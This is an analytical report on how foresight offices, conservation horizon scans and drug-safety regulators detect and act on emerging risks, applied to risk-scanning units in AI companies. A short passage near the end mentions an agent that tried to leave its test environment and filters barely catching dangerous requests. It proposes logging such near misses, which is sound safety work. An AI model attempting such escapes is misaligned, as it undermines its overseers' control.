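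The office's influence often depended on the defense secretary's priorities and relationship with its director, according to an article in the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser* (2025). Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall. Jim Baker succeeded Marshall in May 2015. The *Washington Post* reported that Baker's appointment reflected then-secretary Ashton Carter's wish for assessments of near-term threats alongside the long-range studies.

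According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed on 13 March 2025. He moved its civilian staff to "mission critical positions", cancelled its contracts and asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it in line with his priorities. Five weeks earlier Senator Chuck Grassley, a long-standing critic of the office, had questioned whether it was still doing its job and asked for details of the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and of a decade of contracts. Fox News reported that when the office closed, he welcomed a saving of more than $20 million a year.

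Grassley's question was fair, because an office that exists to write net assessments should be able to list them. Secrecy and a direct line to the top also make it easy for standards to slip unnoticed. But Hegseth could have dealt with poor contracts by auditing them, and dispersing the staff lost experience that a rebuilt office would need. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) argues that closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and leave it worse at understanding Chinese strategy.

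In October 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form with a smaller budget. The Department of Defense's (2026) August list of key officials still shows both the office and the director's post as disestablished. The list covers only senior positions, so it could omit a smaller office under a more junior head. Such a head would probably have less access to the secretary than Marshall had.

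The Strategic Futures Group, the intelligence agencies' long-range forecasters, worked for the director of national intelligence and wrote *Global Trends*, a public report that has appeared about every four years since 1997, usually around the start of a presidential term. In August 2025 the director at the time, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was closing the group. She said that its draft of the next report broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Outsiders can't judge the first charge without seeing the draft. The second is strange, because a 20-year forecast may well be inconvenient for a president's current policies. The rest of the director's office has also been shrinking. DiMolfetta (2026), in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, reported that the acting director had removed roughly 50 people within days.

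| Body | Patron | What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Horizon Scanning Centre | Chief scientific adviser | Merged into a joint team in 2014 | Reorganisation, to bring the work closer to decisions |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Head of the civil service; Prime Minister's Office | Still running | Lasting patrons and no change of ruling party |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress, through a two-party board | Lost its funding in 1995 | A new majority that thought it wasteful |
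| Office of Net Assessment | Defense secretary | Closed in March 2025, then reportedly restored at a lower rank | A new secretary and complaints about its output |
| Strategic Futures Group | Director of national intelligence | Closure announced in August 2025 | The director's objections to a draft report |

Senior people openly decided to close each of the American offices. None closed because its staff were quietly borrowed for other work, which is what a protected budget is meant to prevent. Such a budget would not have saved them, because the people who closed them had the power to remove the protection. The cases provide less evidence about slow erosion, which leaves fewer traces in public records, but they suggest that a change of leadership is at least as dangerous to a foresight unit as a busy quarter. An AI company that sets up a unit because one executive believes in it should expect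 to lose it when that executive leaves.

The conservation scan has outlasted several of these bodies and has almost no budget to cut. In 2019 its annual budget was £9,000, provided by the Natural Environment Research Council and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, and the organisers often spent less. Most of the real cost was panel members' time, which their employers paid for. A company could copy the scan for the price of a few days' computing, but a panel that meets once a year can't reproduce a fault in an AI model. The scan also depends on its organisers, as the Pentagon's office depended on Marshall. BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* credits the long-standing leadership of Sutherland and Ann Thornton.

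### Does a scan find anything?

Ten years after the first scan, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues traced each of its 15 issues through the scientific literature and the news (*Ten Years On*, 2019). They found that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have drawn widespread attention and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

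Of the 15 issues, 11 (73 per cent) had at least a moderate effect, a respectable result for a list that deliberately favoured obscure subjects. Later accounts describe the result more favourably. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote that "almost all" the issues had grown in importance. The introduction to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* calls the top five "major global issues", although the original claim was only that they appeared to have widespread salience and effects.

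Fifteen issues is also a very small sample. Even if it were randomly drawn from what such panels choose, 11 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about half to nine-tenths. The panel also largely assessed its own work, since eight of the review's nine authors had co-written the first scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, by Sutherland, Clout and colleagues. They reported the three failures openly, but they could still have been generous in judging whether an effect was "moderate".

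A more serious difficulty is that coverage in newspapers and journals measures only attention. Synthetic meat is among the five great successes, yet nobody could buy meat grown from cells in 2019, and no country allowed its sale until Singapore did at the end of 2020. The panel correctly foresaw that people would talk about it a great deal, but whether it would save any forest was still unknown. An AI unit that scored itself by later press coverage would learn to pick risks that attract coverage, even if they were not the most serious.

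The marine biologist Richard Thompson and colleagues had described microplastics in *Science* in 2004, five years before the scan. The panel recognised that a subject known to a few specialists deserved a much wider audience. This takes a different skill from finding a danger that nobody has noticed, but it is useful and probably most of what a scanning unit in an AI company would do, since somebody in customer support or a university clinic will often have seen the problem first.

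Above all, the review has no comparison group. Scientific publishing grew greatly in those ten years, and some topics on any list of promising environmental issues from 2009 would have grown with it. If three-quarters of the issues the panel rejected had also become important, its scoring would have added nothing. The review also cannot show what the panel missed, because it started from the 15 issues on the list. To measure misses, someone would have to list the biggest surprises in conservation between 2009 and 2019 without looking at the scans, then count how many the scans had left out.

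The organisers could fix much of this cheaply. The 2026 panel rejected 81 issues, 20 of them after discussion at the workshop. In 2036, someone who has never served on the panel could rate how much all 96 issues had grown, without knowing which ones it chose. If the 15 chosen issues had grown no more than the 20 rejected after discussion, the workshop would be hard to justify as a way of picking issues that will grow, though collecting them might still be worthwhile. EFSA offers a larger sample in food safety, since it passed over 31 closely examined issues in 2024 alone. Following up those 31 and the seven it accepted would show whether it chose well, which its annual counts do not show.

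Infectious disease looks like a better subject for evaluation, because an outbreak is easier to recognise than a shift in land use. But the warnings are often too general to score. In 2008 *Global Trends* described a possible pandemic of a new respiratory illness and named a SARS-type coronavirus among the candidates. This was impressive, but epidemiologists had been expecting a pandemic of some kind for decades, and the report did not predict when it would come. Miles and colleagues accept that nobody can predict which diseases will emerge. They suggest that scanners look for conditions that make an outbreak more likely, such as closer contact between people and infected animals. Evaluators could score those warnings by comparing how often outbreaks occurred in places that scanners had marked as risky and in places that they had not.

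### Read and then ignored

People who work in foresight often complain that officials read their reports, praise them and carry on as before. They usually take comfort in the belief that the work still prepares officials for a crisis. In their view, a minister who has thought through a blockade or an epidemic will recognise the early signs and spend less time doubting them, even if she has forgotten the report.

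The two accounts can describe the same events. CNAS credits the Office of Net Assessment with seeing in the 1990s that China meant to challenge the American-led order, several decades before this became the common view. A critic could call that a warning that Washington ignored for years. A defender could answer that the office spent the time developing ideas that the armed forces later took up, such as Air-Sea Battle, a concept for fighting a war with China. The defender's argument is stronger here because other people used what the office produced. In many cases, the only evidence is a report and someone's memory of finding it stimulating.

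Preparation can also focus attention on the wrong threat. The official British inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. This is a reason to rehearse several versions of a danger and to ask participants afterwards what would make them abandon the plan.

The review of the conservation scan provides a little evidence on this: Sutherland and colleagues found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the 2009 issues, and more involved in them. But microplastics were widely reported by then, so the organisations would have heard of them without the scan. Some of the influence may also have come through the panel itself. The panel for *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) included people from the Natural Environment Research Council, which helps to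 pay for the scan, and from the magazine *WIRED*. A funder's employee who spends a day arguing about 35 issues will probably remember more of them than one who receives the paper by email. If so, the best way to prepare executives for new issues is to include them on the panel.

To test whether a foresight unit's briefings prepare people or are ignored, someone has to state in advance whose behaviour should change and how. A government can't easily run a controlled experiment on a single prime minister, but a large AI company could run one on its teams. If it has 12 teams that handle user complaints, for example, its scanning unit could brief six of them, chosen at random, about a suspected harm and brief the other six the next quarter. Over the weeks after the first briefing, the unit would place the same 40 ambiguous complaints in every team's queue, 20 that are signs of the harm and 20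 that look similar but are harmless. If the briefed teams pass on more of the real warnings and no more of the harmless complaints, the briefing has prepared them. If they pass on more of both, it has only made them nervous. If the two groups of teams do not differ, the briefing has been neglected and the unit should change how it reports.

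## How do drug-safety teams turn scattered reports into decisions?

The foresight offices in Britain, Singapore and the United States could warn a minister or a general, but nobody had to answer them. By contrast, when staff at a drug regulator suspect that a medicine causes a harm missing from its leaflet, written rules specify who must respond and usually set a deadline. Regulators developed these rules over some sixty years, often after a drug had hurt many people.

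### Thalidomide and the reporting schemes that followed

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as a sedative that seemed unusually safe. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and mothers who took it had more than 10,000 children with missing or shortened limbs and other damage. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, warned the company, which withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks. That December William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* that he had seen severe abnormalities in almost a fifth of babies whose mothers took thalidomide.

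Each man worked from the cases he happened to know about. Limb defects of this kind were so rare that a handful in one city stood out, but no office was adding up cases across cities. There had also been an earlier hint of trouble at the end of 1960, when a Scottish doctor asked in the *British Medical Journal* whether thalidomide was damaging his patients' nerves. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing the drug for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wondered what a drug that harmed nerves might do to a foetus, and she never approved it. She didn't know about the birth defects, but she treated the reported nerve damage as a sign that the drug might do worse harm.

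In 1964 Britain began asking doctors to report suspected side effects on prepaid yellow cards, and the Yellow Card scheme still runs. The World Health Organization started a pilot project with ten countries in 1968 to pool such reports, since a reaction that strikes one patient in 100,000 may turn up only a few times in any one country. The work moved to Sweden in 1978, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre now runs the shared database, VigiBase. By March 2021 it held more than 20 million reports from over 140 countries, according to *Big data- and machine learning-based analysis of a global pharmacovigilance database*. The European Union has its own database, EudraVigilance, which covered nearly 17.9 million cases by the end of 2025, as EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) records. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency.)

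Doctors and patients can send a report if they only suspect that a drug caused harm. Any single case may be a coincidence, so the reporting schemes collect weak evidence in bulk and leave specialists to judge it.

### Who must act, and by when

The European procedure has six steps. Most of the later ones involve the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), an expert committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) that meets monthly. The table combines EMA's guideline with its *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), which updates the guideline.

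| Step | What it settles | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Does this pairing of drug and harm deserve a closer look? | EMA for drugs licensed across the EU; national regulators for the rest; companies for their own | Screening at least every six months, monthly for many drugs |
| Validate | Is there enough evidence to go on? | Whoever found the signal | No standard limit |
| Confirm | Should the committee examine it? | One committee member, the rapporteur, or a lead country | 30 days |
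| Prioritise | How urgent is it, and which procedure fits? | The committee | A committee meeting |
| Assess | Does the drug probably cause the harm? | The company sends data; an appointed rapporteur leads the analysis | Usually two months for the company, then 60 days for the committee |
| Recommend | Change the leaflet, warn doctors, order a study, or nothing? | The committee, with a second committee's endorsement for drugs licensed across the EU | Second committee meets two weeks later; publication within a month |

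Including the wait for a meeting, one full round takes five or six months from the day somebody validates the signal. The process is faster for urgent problems. A company that finds one must tell regulators within three working days, and regulators can restrict a drug before the assessment ends. The guideline asks companies not to overload this channel with less important matters.

A rapporteur who declines to confirm a signal must write down why and send the reasons to EMA and the whole committee. The reasons might be that the leaflet already covers the harm, or that the new data add little to an earlier review. A colleague can later reopen the question and see what the rapporteur believed. This routine European practice is close to what Wagner wanted from Israeli analysts who discount a warning.

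At the third step, the rapporteur confirms only that the committee should spend time on the signal, so the label "confirmed" is misleading. This low bar lets a junior assessor pass on a worrying pattern without staking her reputation on the drug being dangerous. An AI company's scanning unit would need a similar grade for its findings, somewhere between "odd" and "proven".

### Comparing one drug with all the others

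Nobody can read 17.9 million cases, so regulators use statistics to choose which ones to read. Because they generally don't know how many people took a drug, they check whether one harm makes up a larger share of its reports than of other drugs' reports, a pattern called disproportionality.

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one drug, 10 of which mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 500 of which mention it.

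| | Liver failure | Any other harm | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 10 | b = 190 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The most common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which *Mining and analysis of drug-induced shock adverse reactions* gives in this form:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Liver failure makes up 5 per cent of the drug's reports and 0.5 per cent of reports for all other drugs, so the ratio is 10. Analysts usually look further if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, is at least 4. In this example it is about 80. A large database contains so many drug-harm pairs that some will meet these thresholds by chance, so *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA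 Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japanese reports, also corrects for the number of comparisons.

Another measure, the information component (IC), compares the observed number of reports, O, with the number to expect, E, if the drug and the harm had nothing to do with each other. To find E, multiply the drug's reports by all reports of the harm and divide by the size of the database. In the example that is 200 × 510 / 100,200, or about 1.02. Then:

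IC = log2((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

This gives log2(10.5 / 1.52), or about 2.8. Zero would mean as many reports as expected, and each extra point doubles the ratio of actual to expected reports, so 2.8 means roughly seven times the expected number.

*Updated Insights on Cardiac and Vascular Risks of Proton Pump Inhibitors* explains that adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts prevents a lot of false alarms. Suppose a new drug has one report of a rare harm and an expected count of 0.01. The raw count is 100 times the expected number, but the adjustment reduces the ratio to about three, so that one report doesn't count for much. Analysts also want the lower end of the IC's 95 per cent range to be above zero, a test that the ten liver cases pass and the single report fails.

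A ratio of 10 is a reason to read the ten reports, but it does not show that the drug damages livers. Doctors may prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already failing, or a newspaper article may have prompted patients to write in. The ratio also does not measure how common the harm is among people who took the drug. *Vasopressors and Risk of Acute Mesenteric Ischemia* makes explicit that the denominator is the number of reports about each group of drugs. Ten cases would be one in 200 if 2,000 people took the drug and one in a million if ten million took it, but the ratio would be 10 either way.

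A low ratio does not clear a drug either. Suppose the same drug also causes a harmless rash, and patients send in another 1,800 reports about it. The ten liver cases are now 0.5 per cent of the drug's reports, so the ratio drops to 1 and the statistical signal vanishes, although the number of liver cases has not changed. For this reason the European guideline lets assessors pursue a drug-reaction pair that the statistics did not flag and drop one that they did. *Osilodrostat Safety Profile* likewise calls for further pharmacological studies before anyone treats such a result as confirmed.

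Reading the individual cases can provide evidence that the count of reports does not. Assessors look for patients who recovered after stopping the drug and fell ill again after restarting it. They also check whether larger doses did more harm, and whether different patients developed symptoms at a similar time after starting the drug.

### How much gets through

In 2025 EudraVigilance received about 1.77 million reports and follow-ups, covering about 1.1 million individual cases. EMA's own team examined 1,201 potential signals. It closed 894 of them (74 per cent), kept 99 under watch, was still working on 175 at the end of the year, and sent 33 (2.7 per cent) to the committee. National regulators sent the committee another 27, for a total of 60.

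Of these 60 signals, 26 led to new wording in the information for doctors and patients, and one led to a formal review at European level. The committee judged routine monitoring sufficient for 12 and had not finished assessing the other 21 by December. About two-thirds of the signals it had settled by then led to new wording. As a share of all signals in a year, including unsettled ones, the figure ranged from 25 to 49 per cent over the past decade.

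An earlier study covered the committee's first six years. According to Citeline, regulators assessed 26,000 potential signals in that time and the committee made 453 recommendations, just over half of them for changes to drug labels. EMA officials concluded that the system performed well, but they were assessing their own system and thought a comparison with other regulators would be useful.

Europe's drug regulators close three-quarters of their signals after a detailed look, which should reassure managers of a scanning unit when most of its leads come to nothing. The high success rate at the end of the process may mean that assessors choose well, or that they forward only the signals they are surest of and discard real harms along with the false ones. As with the conservation scan's rejected issues, someone would have to follow up the 894 closed signals to find out.

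The list of the 60 shows why it helps to accept reports of any harm, not just those on a preset list. It includes skin reactions around the tattoos of people taking certain cancer drugs, and a prostate cancer drug that makes a blood test for a heart medicine read too high. No safety team would have thought to list either in advance. Clozapine, a schizophrenia treatment prescribed since the 1970s, produced three signals in 2025, including one for appendicitis. Because old products can still produce new safety signals, AI companies have reason to keep monitoring their older models.

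Screening the database supplied 68 per cent of EMA's potential signals. Another 27 per cent came from scientific papers and 4 per cent from other regulators.

Drug companies contributed few safety signals through the notification system set up for them. From February 2018, makers of selected drugs had to search the EudraVigilance database and notify regulators of signals that needed official analysis. By the end of 2025, regulators had received 61 of these notifications, considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Companies could also put a finding in a periodic safety report or apply to change the leaflet, so the low count doesn't prove that they withheld findings. It does suggest that making a second party search the same data adds little. A regulation that took effect in August 2025 dropped the notification duty, though companies must still use the database and report urgent problems.

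The procedure's deadlines also start late, because they run from the moment somebody validates a signal, which may be years after the first patient fell ill. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues at Oxford studied 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 and found a median of six years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal. Most reactions are never reported. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir put the median unreported share at 94 per cent.

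### Why reports missed the harm from Vioxx

Doctors can overlook a drug's side effect when patients often suffer the same harm for other reasons. Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was gentler on the stomach than older drugs but raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

Merck had been testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial, patients on the drug had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year, nearly double the 0.78 among those on a placebo. But a doctor with 50 such patients on the drug for a year would have expected about 0.75 events instead of 0.4. No doctor could notice that difference, and a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis already has several likely causes. So hardly anyone had reason to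 suspect the drug and report the event.

Thalidomide caused birth defects so unusual that Lenz needed only a few cases to suspect the drug. Rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common in rich countries that a few cases among its users would not have stood out. Finding a harm like that requires comparing people who take the drug with similar people who don't.

By 2000, researchers had made such a comparison in a trial of about 8,000 patients. Those on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which was possible, and the FDA did not add the finding to the drug's label until 2002. The reporting system missed the harm, and the people who saw it in other evidence took years to agree on what it meant. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching health records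 and insurance claims, which lets analysts compare groups of patients without waiting for a doctor to suspect a problem.

### Who paid for safety work, and who decided

Under a 1992 law, drug companies paid the FDA fees, and the agency promised to review their applications faster. The fees were the main source of new money for the FDA's drug work, but for the first decade the agency could spend them only on the review process, not on monitoring drugs after approval. To keep collecting them, it also had to keep spending a set amount of its ordinary budget on reviews, so when that budget was tight, its other activities lost funding. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that those activities had shrunk as a share of the FDA's spending.

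The fees were a protected budget, and they made reviews much quicker, as intended. But the law protected work that already had deadlines and paying customers. A general reserve for AI safety could likewise end up paying only for release tests.

Congress loosened the rule in stages. The 2002 renewal let the FDA spend fees on monitoring newly approved drugs for their first two years on the market, or three years for drugs with particular risks. In 2007, after Vioxx, Congress removed the time limit and added $225 million over five years for drug safety.

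More money did not settle who made the final decisions about a drug's safety. David Graham, an FDA safety officer who had studied rofecoxib (Vioxx) in patient records, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the agency could not protect the public against another Vioxx. He complained that the office that had approved a drug also decided what to do about its dangers, so admitting a serious problem meant admitting a mistake. Safety staff could only advise. The FDA's managers replied that the approving office knew each drug best and that somebody had to weigh harms against benefits, which a unit devoted to harms might not do well.

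Two official reviews in 2006 largely agreed with Graham about the structure. The Government Accountability Office found that the safety office had no clear role in decisions and no independent authority. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval. In 2009 the FDA agreed to give the safety office an equal voice. The managers were right to raise the benefits of drugs, because taking a useful drug off the market also hurts people. Shared authority addresses that concern better than a safety veto would, and it still prevents the approving office from being the only judge of its own decisions.

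### Reports about AI

The nearest public equivalent for AI is a set of databases that collect news stories. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database have recorded more than a thousand incidents, and the OECD runs a monitor that gathers them automatically from news reports. By comparison, Europe's drug database took in about 1.1 million cases in one year. If a developer or safety institute calculated a reporting ratio from a few thousand press reports, it would mainly measure which companies journalists write about.

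Drug reports also come largely from people trained to recognise an illness. Patients in Europe sent about 6 per cent of the 2025 reports through regulators and companies, and health workers and firms supplied most of the rest. Nobody has the doctor's role when a man talks to a chatbot until four every morning. Teachers, therapists and helpline staff come closest, and a scanning unit could recruit some of them as regular reporters at little cost.

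European law requires companies to report some AI harms. This duty is separate from the qualified alerts that the EU's panel of independent experts can send. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory has ten days to report that its model was involved in a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. The AI Act sets similar limits for makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. But the Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* page reports that a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 set new dates for the high-risk rules, and *The National Law Review* gives those dates as December 2027 and August 2028. Until the rules apply, the reporting duty for high-risk systems covers few systems.

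These AI reporting duties will be better at documenting disasters than at revealing patterns. The maker of a high-risk system has to report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, whereas a doctor can file a yellow card on suspicion alone. The AI duties also cover only serious harm, so, like OpenAI's incident plan, they miss mild complaints that matter only in large numbers. European drug regulators, by contrast, have required companies to send in non-serious reports since 2017, and these made up about a quarter of the reports EudraVigilance received in 2025.

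The best data are inside the companies. Anthropic has described a tool, Clio, that groups conversations by subject so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, which was over a million of its more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI could calculate that rate because it knew how many people used ChatGPT, whereas drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug. The same gap is a serious obstacle for an outside database of AI harms, but a small one for a scanning unit inside a company that can see the logs.

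OpenAI's estimate still has the Vioxx problem. Many people think about suicide without ever using a chatbot, so a count doesn't show whether the product makes it more or less likely. A developer could learn more by comparing versions, because it often releases a new one to some users before others. If 1 per cent of users normally show signs of some harm, about 43,000 people on each version would usually be enough to detect a rise to 1.2 per cent. A large developer could find that many in an afternoon, while a drug company would need an enormous trial. The developer would have to assign users to versions at random, follow them for long enough, and decide beforehand what to count. It should also stop the test if the new version was clearly hurting people.

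Deciding what to count is hard. Drug regulators share a medical dictionary, MedDRA, with standard terms for every reaction. Even so, *Vasopressors and Risk of Acute Mesenteric Ischemia* had to combine five terms to find cases of lost blood flow to the intestine. AI has many competing lists of harms. Ziosi and colleagues count a growing number of them, some for a single setting such as chatbots or deepfakes, and find that ways of anticipating misuse are still immature. One company may file a case under "emotional reliance" and another under "user well-being", and nobody will notice that they have seen the same thing. A scanning unit could start with 20 or 30 plain descriptions, keep the user's own words beside each, and recode old cases when it adds a new description.

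AI models change more often than medicines. A drug signal usually concerns an active substance, which is the same in every packet and every year, whereas a developer may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year and change its hidden instructions even more often. If eight similar complaints are spread evenly over four versions, each version has two, fewer than the three cases that analysts normally require, so a unit that counted each version separately would find no signal. It should pool versions first and separate them afterwards, which works only if the company records which version each user had. Updating rules also takes time. EMA scheduled a guideline revision for the second quarter of 2026 to reflect a legal change of August 2025, but in August 2026 its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page still listed updates for the change as future work. A year's delay is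 tolerable for medicines, but an AI model could be replaced before the rules were updated.

Conversations with a chatbot can reveal more than a medical record, and companies have good reasons not to share them. Drug safety has a workable way to share sensitive reports. Regulators can read every field of a case report, companies that sign a confidentiality undertaking can see a limited part of reports that others submitted, and the public gets totals and edited case details. After a data-protection audit, EMA also told everyone who sends reports which personal details to mask. A developer could give a safety institute the same kind of graded access to complaints. Users would have to know about this, and the company should admit that some would stop confiding in the product.

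The method is least useful against harms so large that nobody can wait for the first case. Requiring three reports is reasonable for a rash but not for an engineered epidemic. Still, the European definition of a signal already includes information from experiments, and a unit could treat near misses as reports, such as a dangerous request that a filter barely caught or an agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment. Engineers often fix such problems the same day and forget them. If they also had to send a two-line note to someone who keeps count, that person might notice repeated attempts before one succeeded.

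## How do exploratory units get drawn into existing priorities, and what resists it?

Many exploratory units drift towards the questions their hosts were already asking. This can happen even if nobody opposes the unit, because people put effort into whatever has recently produced results, and searching for new risks seldom has. European drug regulators must give written reasons when they reject a warning, but most exploratory units have no such rule to protect them.

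James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) is the classic account of the problem. It distinguishes exploration, which covers searching, experimenting and taking risks, from exploitation, which covers refining and carrying out what an organisation already knows how to do. An organisation that only explores collects half-developed ideas and gets little use out of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre way of working. The two compete for the same people and money. A board may divide these openly in a budget, but the targets managers set and the results they reward also affect the split, so an organisation can stop exploring without anyone deciding that it should.

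### What fast conformity does to an organisation

March built a small simulation to show one way this happens. It has three parts:

- Reality is a set of 30 questions. The answer to each is 1 or −1, with equal chances.
- Fifty members each hold a belief on every question: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. They start with random beliefs.
- The organisation has a code, meaning the official beliefs in its rules and procedures. The code starts at 0 on every question.

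In each period, the members and the code change each other:

1. Members learn from the code. If the code holds a view and a member disagrees, the member switches to the code's view with probability p1. If the code is 0, the member's belief stays as it is.
2. The code learns from the best-informed members, those who are right on more questions than the code is. If most of them disagree with the code on a question, it may switch to their view. It stays the same with probability (1 − p2)^k, where k is the number of them who disagree with the code minus the number who don't.

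Suppose p2 is 0.5, and four of the best-informed members disagree with the code while one agrees. The majority's margin, k, is then 3, and the code keeps its old view with probability 0.5³, or one in eight. March ran each combination of settings 80 times. The members and the code always converge on identical beliefs, which may be wrong, and then stop changing.

The organisation learns more in the end if its members conform slowly. Suppose the code is wrong on one question and 17 of the 50 members are right. If p1 is 0.9, on average fewer than two of the 17 will still be right after one period. If p1 is 0.1, about 15 will, and the code has time to learn from them. Fast conformity helps individuals at first, because the code is usually closer to the truth than the average member. But the code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it, and fast conformity soon leaves none.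 The best results by far came from a code that learned quickly from members who conformed slowly.

An AI company's safety framework is part of its code, and new staff soon learn it. In the simulation, a 0 in the code doesn't change anyone's beliefs, so a new employee who suspects a danger the framework doesn't mention should keep suspecting it. But if staff treat the framework's list of dangers as complete, leaving one out works like a −1. Staff take the omission as an official view that the danger isn't serious, and those who suspected otherwise gradually change their minds.

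March also divided the members into fast conformers (p1 = 0.9) and slow ones (p1 = 0.1). The mixed organisation finished with more knowledge than one in which everyone conformed at the same average rate. Along the way, the fast conformers enjoyed most of the gains, which came mainly from the slow ones. Nobody has an obvious personal reason to conform slowly while colleagues get ahead by conforming fast, so March thought voluntary choices might not produce the right mix. A scanning unit can be seen as a few posts in which conforming slowly is part of the job.

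The case for such posts is stronger if the world keeps changing. When March gave each answer a 2 per cent chance of flipping in every period, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because members who all agreed could no longer improve it. Giving each member a 10 per cent chance of being replaced in every period prevented this decline, even though recruits knew less on average than the people who left.

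In the simulation, the code picks out the members who are right more often, even though nobody can check beliefs against reality. AI companies have no such mechanism. With an unlisted danger, nobody may know who is right until the harm occurs, and managers are likely to listen to senior or confident people instead. March claimed only that his models suggest some of the considerations. They show how conformity can reduce what an organisation knows, but do not estimate how much it does so in a real company.

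### Why near and certain returns win

Even a company full of independent-minded staff has to decide what they will work on. Levinthal and March (1993) argued in *The Myopia of Learning* that experience pushes those decisions towards exploiting existing knowledge, because the returns are more certain than those from exploration, arrive sooner and appear closer to the people who did the work. They describe a "success trap", in which each success also makes a team better at its current work, so the company gives up more by moving anyone to something else.

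Levinthal and March argue that decision-makers who change jobs quickly will heavily discount distant and uncertain returns. Suppose a manager has one researcher free for a year. On the cyber team, the researcher would certainly fix four known weaknesses. If she searches for unlisted dangers instead, she has a one in ten chance of finding something that matters as much as 100 such weaknesses, so the search is worth ten weaknesses on average. But the importance of what she finds will take three years to become clear, and the manager has a one in five chance of still being in the job by then. If he counts only results that arrive while he is there, the search is worth two weaknesses, and he sends her to the cyber team.

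Experience is an especially poor guide to very rare disasters. Nuclear safety engineers almost never live through a major accident, so Levinthal and March expect them to become overconfident. An AI developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe may likewise conclude that its list of dangers is good enough. But even if a gap in the list had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster at each release, the developer would get through ten releases safely about 60 per cent of the time.

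Companies can also leave exploration to each other. The company that finds a new risk pays for the search, while competitors can use the finding as soon as they hear of it. Each company may therefore do best by waiting for others to search, but if they all wait, there are no findings to use.

Levinthal and March describe the opposite problem, the failure trap, in which an organisation keeps exploring and never gets good at anything. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to do poorly until people have practice with them. A scanning unit that changed subject whenever a lead looked weak would fall into this trap even if it were protected from its host.

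### Six routes of capture

Customers can draw an exploratory unit into their existing priorities by making requests. Staff give priority to a senior reader's request because it shows that somebody wants the work. The CIA Red Cell moved in this direction when the agency timed the unit's papers to the president's schedule.

Sorting reports is a less visible way for exploratory units to be drawn into existing priorities. People sort new reports under the headings they already have. When a report doesn't fit, they put it under the nearest heading or give it low priority. An Israeli officer, for example, reportedly classed Hamas's rehearsals as a "show of force". Because the report has a heading, nobody feels they have ignored it.

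A host can also judge the unit's staff by its own measures of good work. At an AI company that promotes people for meeting release dates, a researcher who has hit three dead ends will look unproductive. The Office of Technology Assessment had a similar problem when some members of Congress judged its studies too slow.

Fear of false alarms makes staff choose safer subjects before anyone tells them to. This is hard to document because unwritten warnings leave no record, but a British government paper on robot rights drew complaints of sensationalism, which a unit might wish to avoid. March's work on competition helps explain the caution. More varied results raise a competitor's chances of finishing both first and last, so a unit that mainly wants to avoid embarrassment will prefer predictable work.

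A reorganisation can absorb an exploratory unit, as happened at OpenAI when several teams came to share the preparedness work. A new leader can also abolish the unit, as a new defense secretary did with the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

Protecting a unit from one way of being drawn into existing priorities can expose it to another. Answering customers' questions gains a unit allies, so one that always refuses may have nobody to defend it when a new leader arrives.

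### What each remedy blocks, and what it costs

| Remedy | Route it mainly blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A direct line to the top | Sorting by old headings, because middle managers can't filter a finding | The unit depends on one leader, whose successor may close it |
| The right to choose some topics | Requests from customers | Sponsors wait longer for answers, and some chosen topics lead nowhere |
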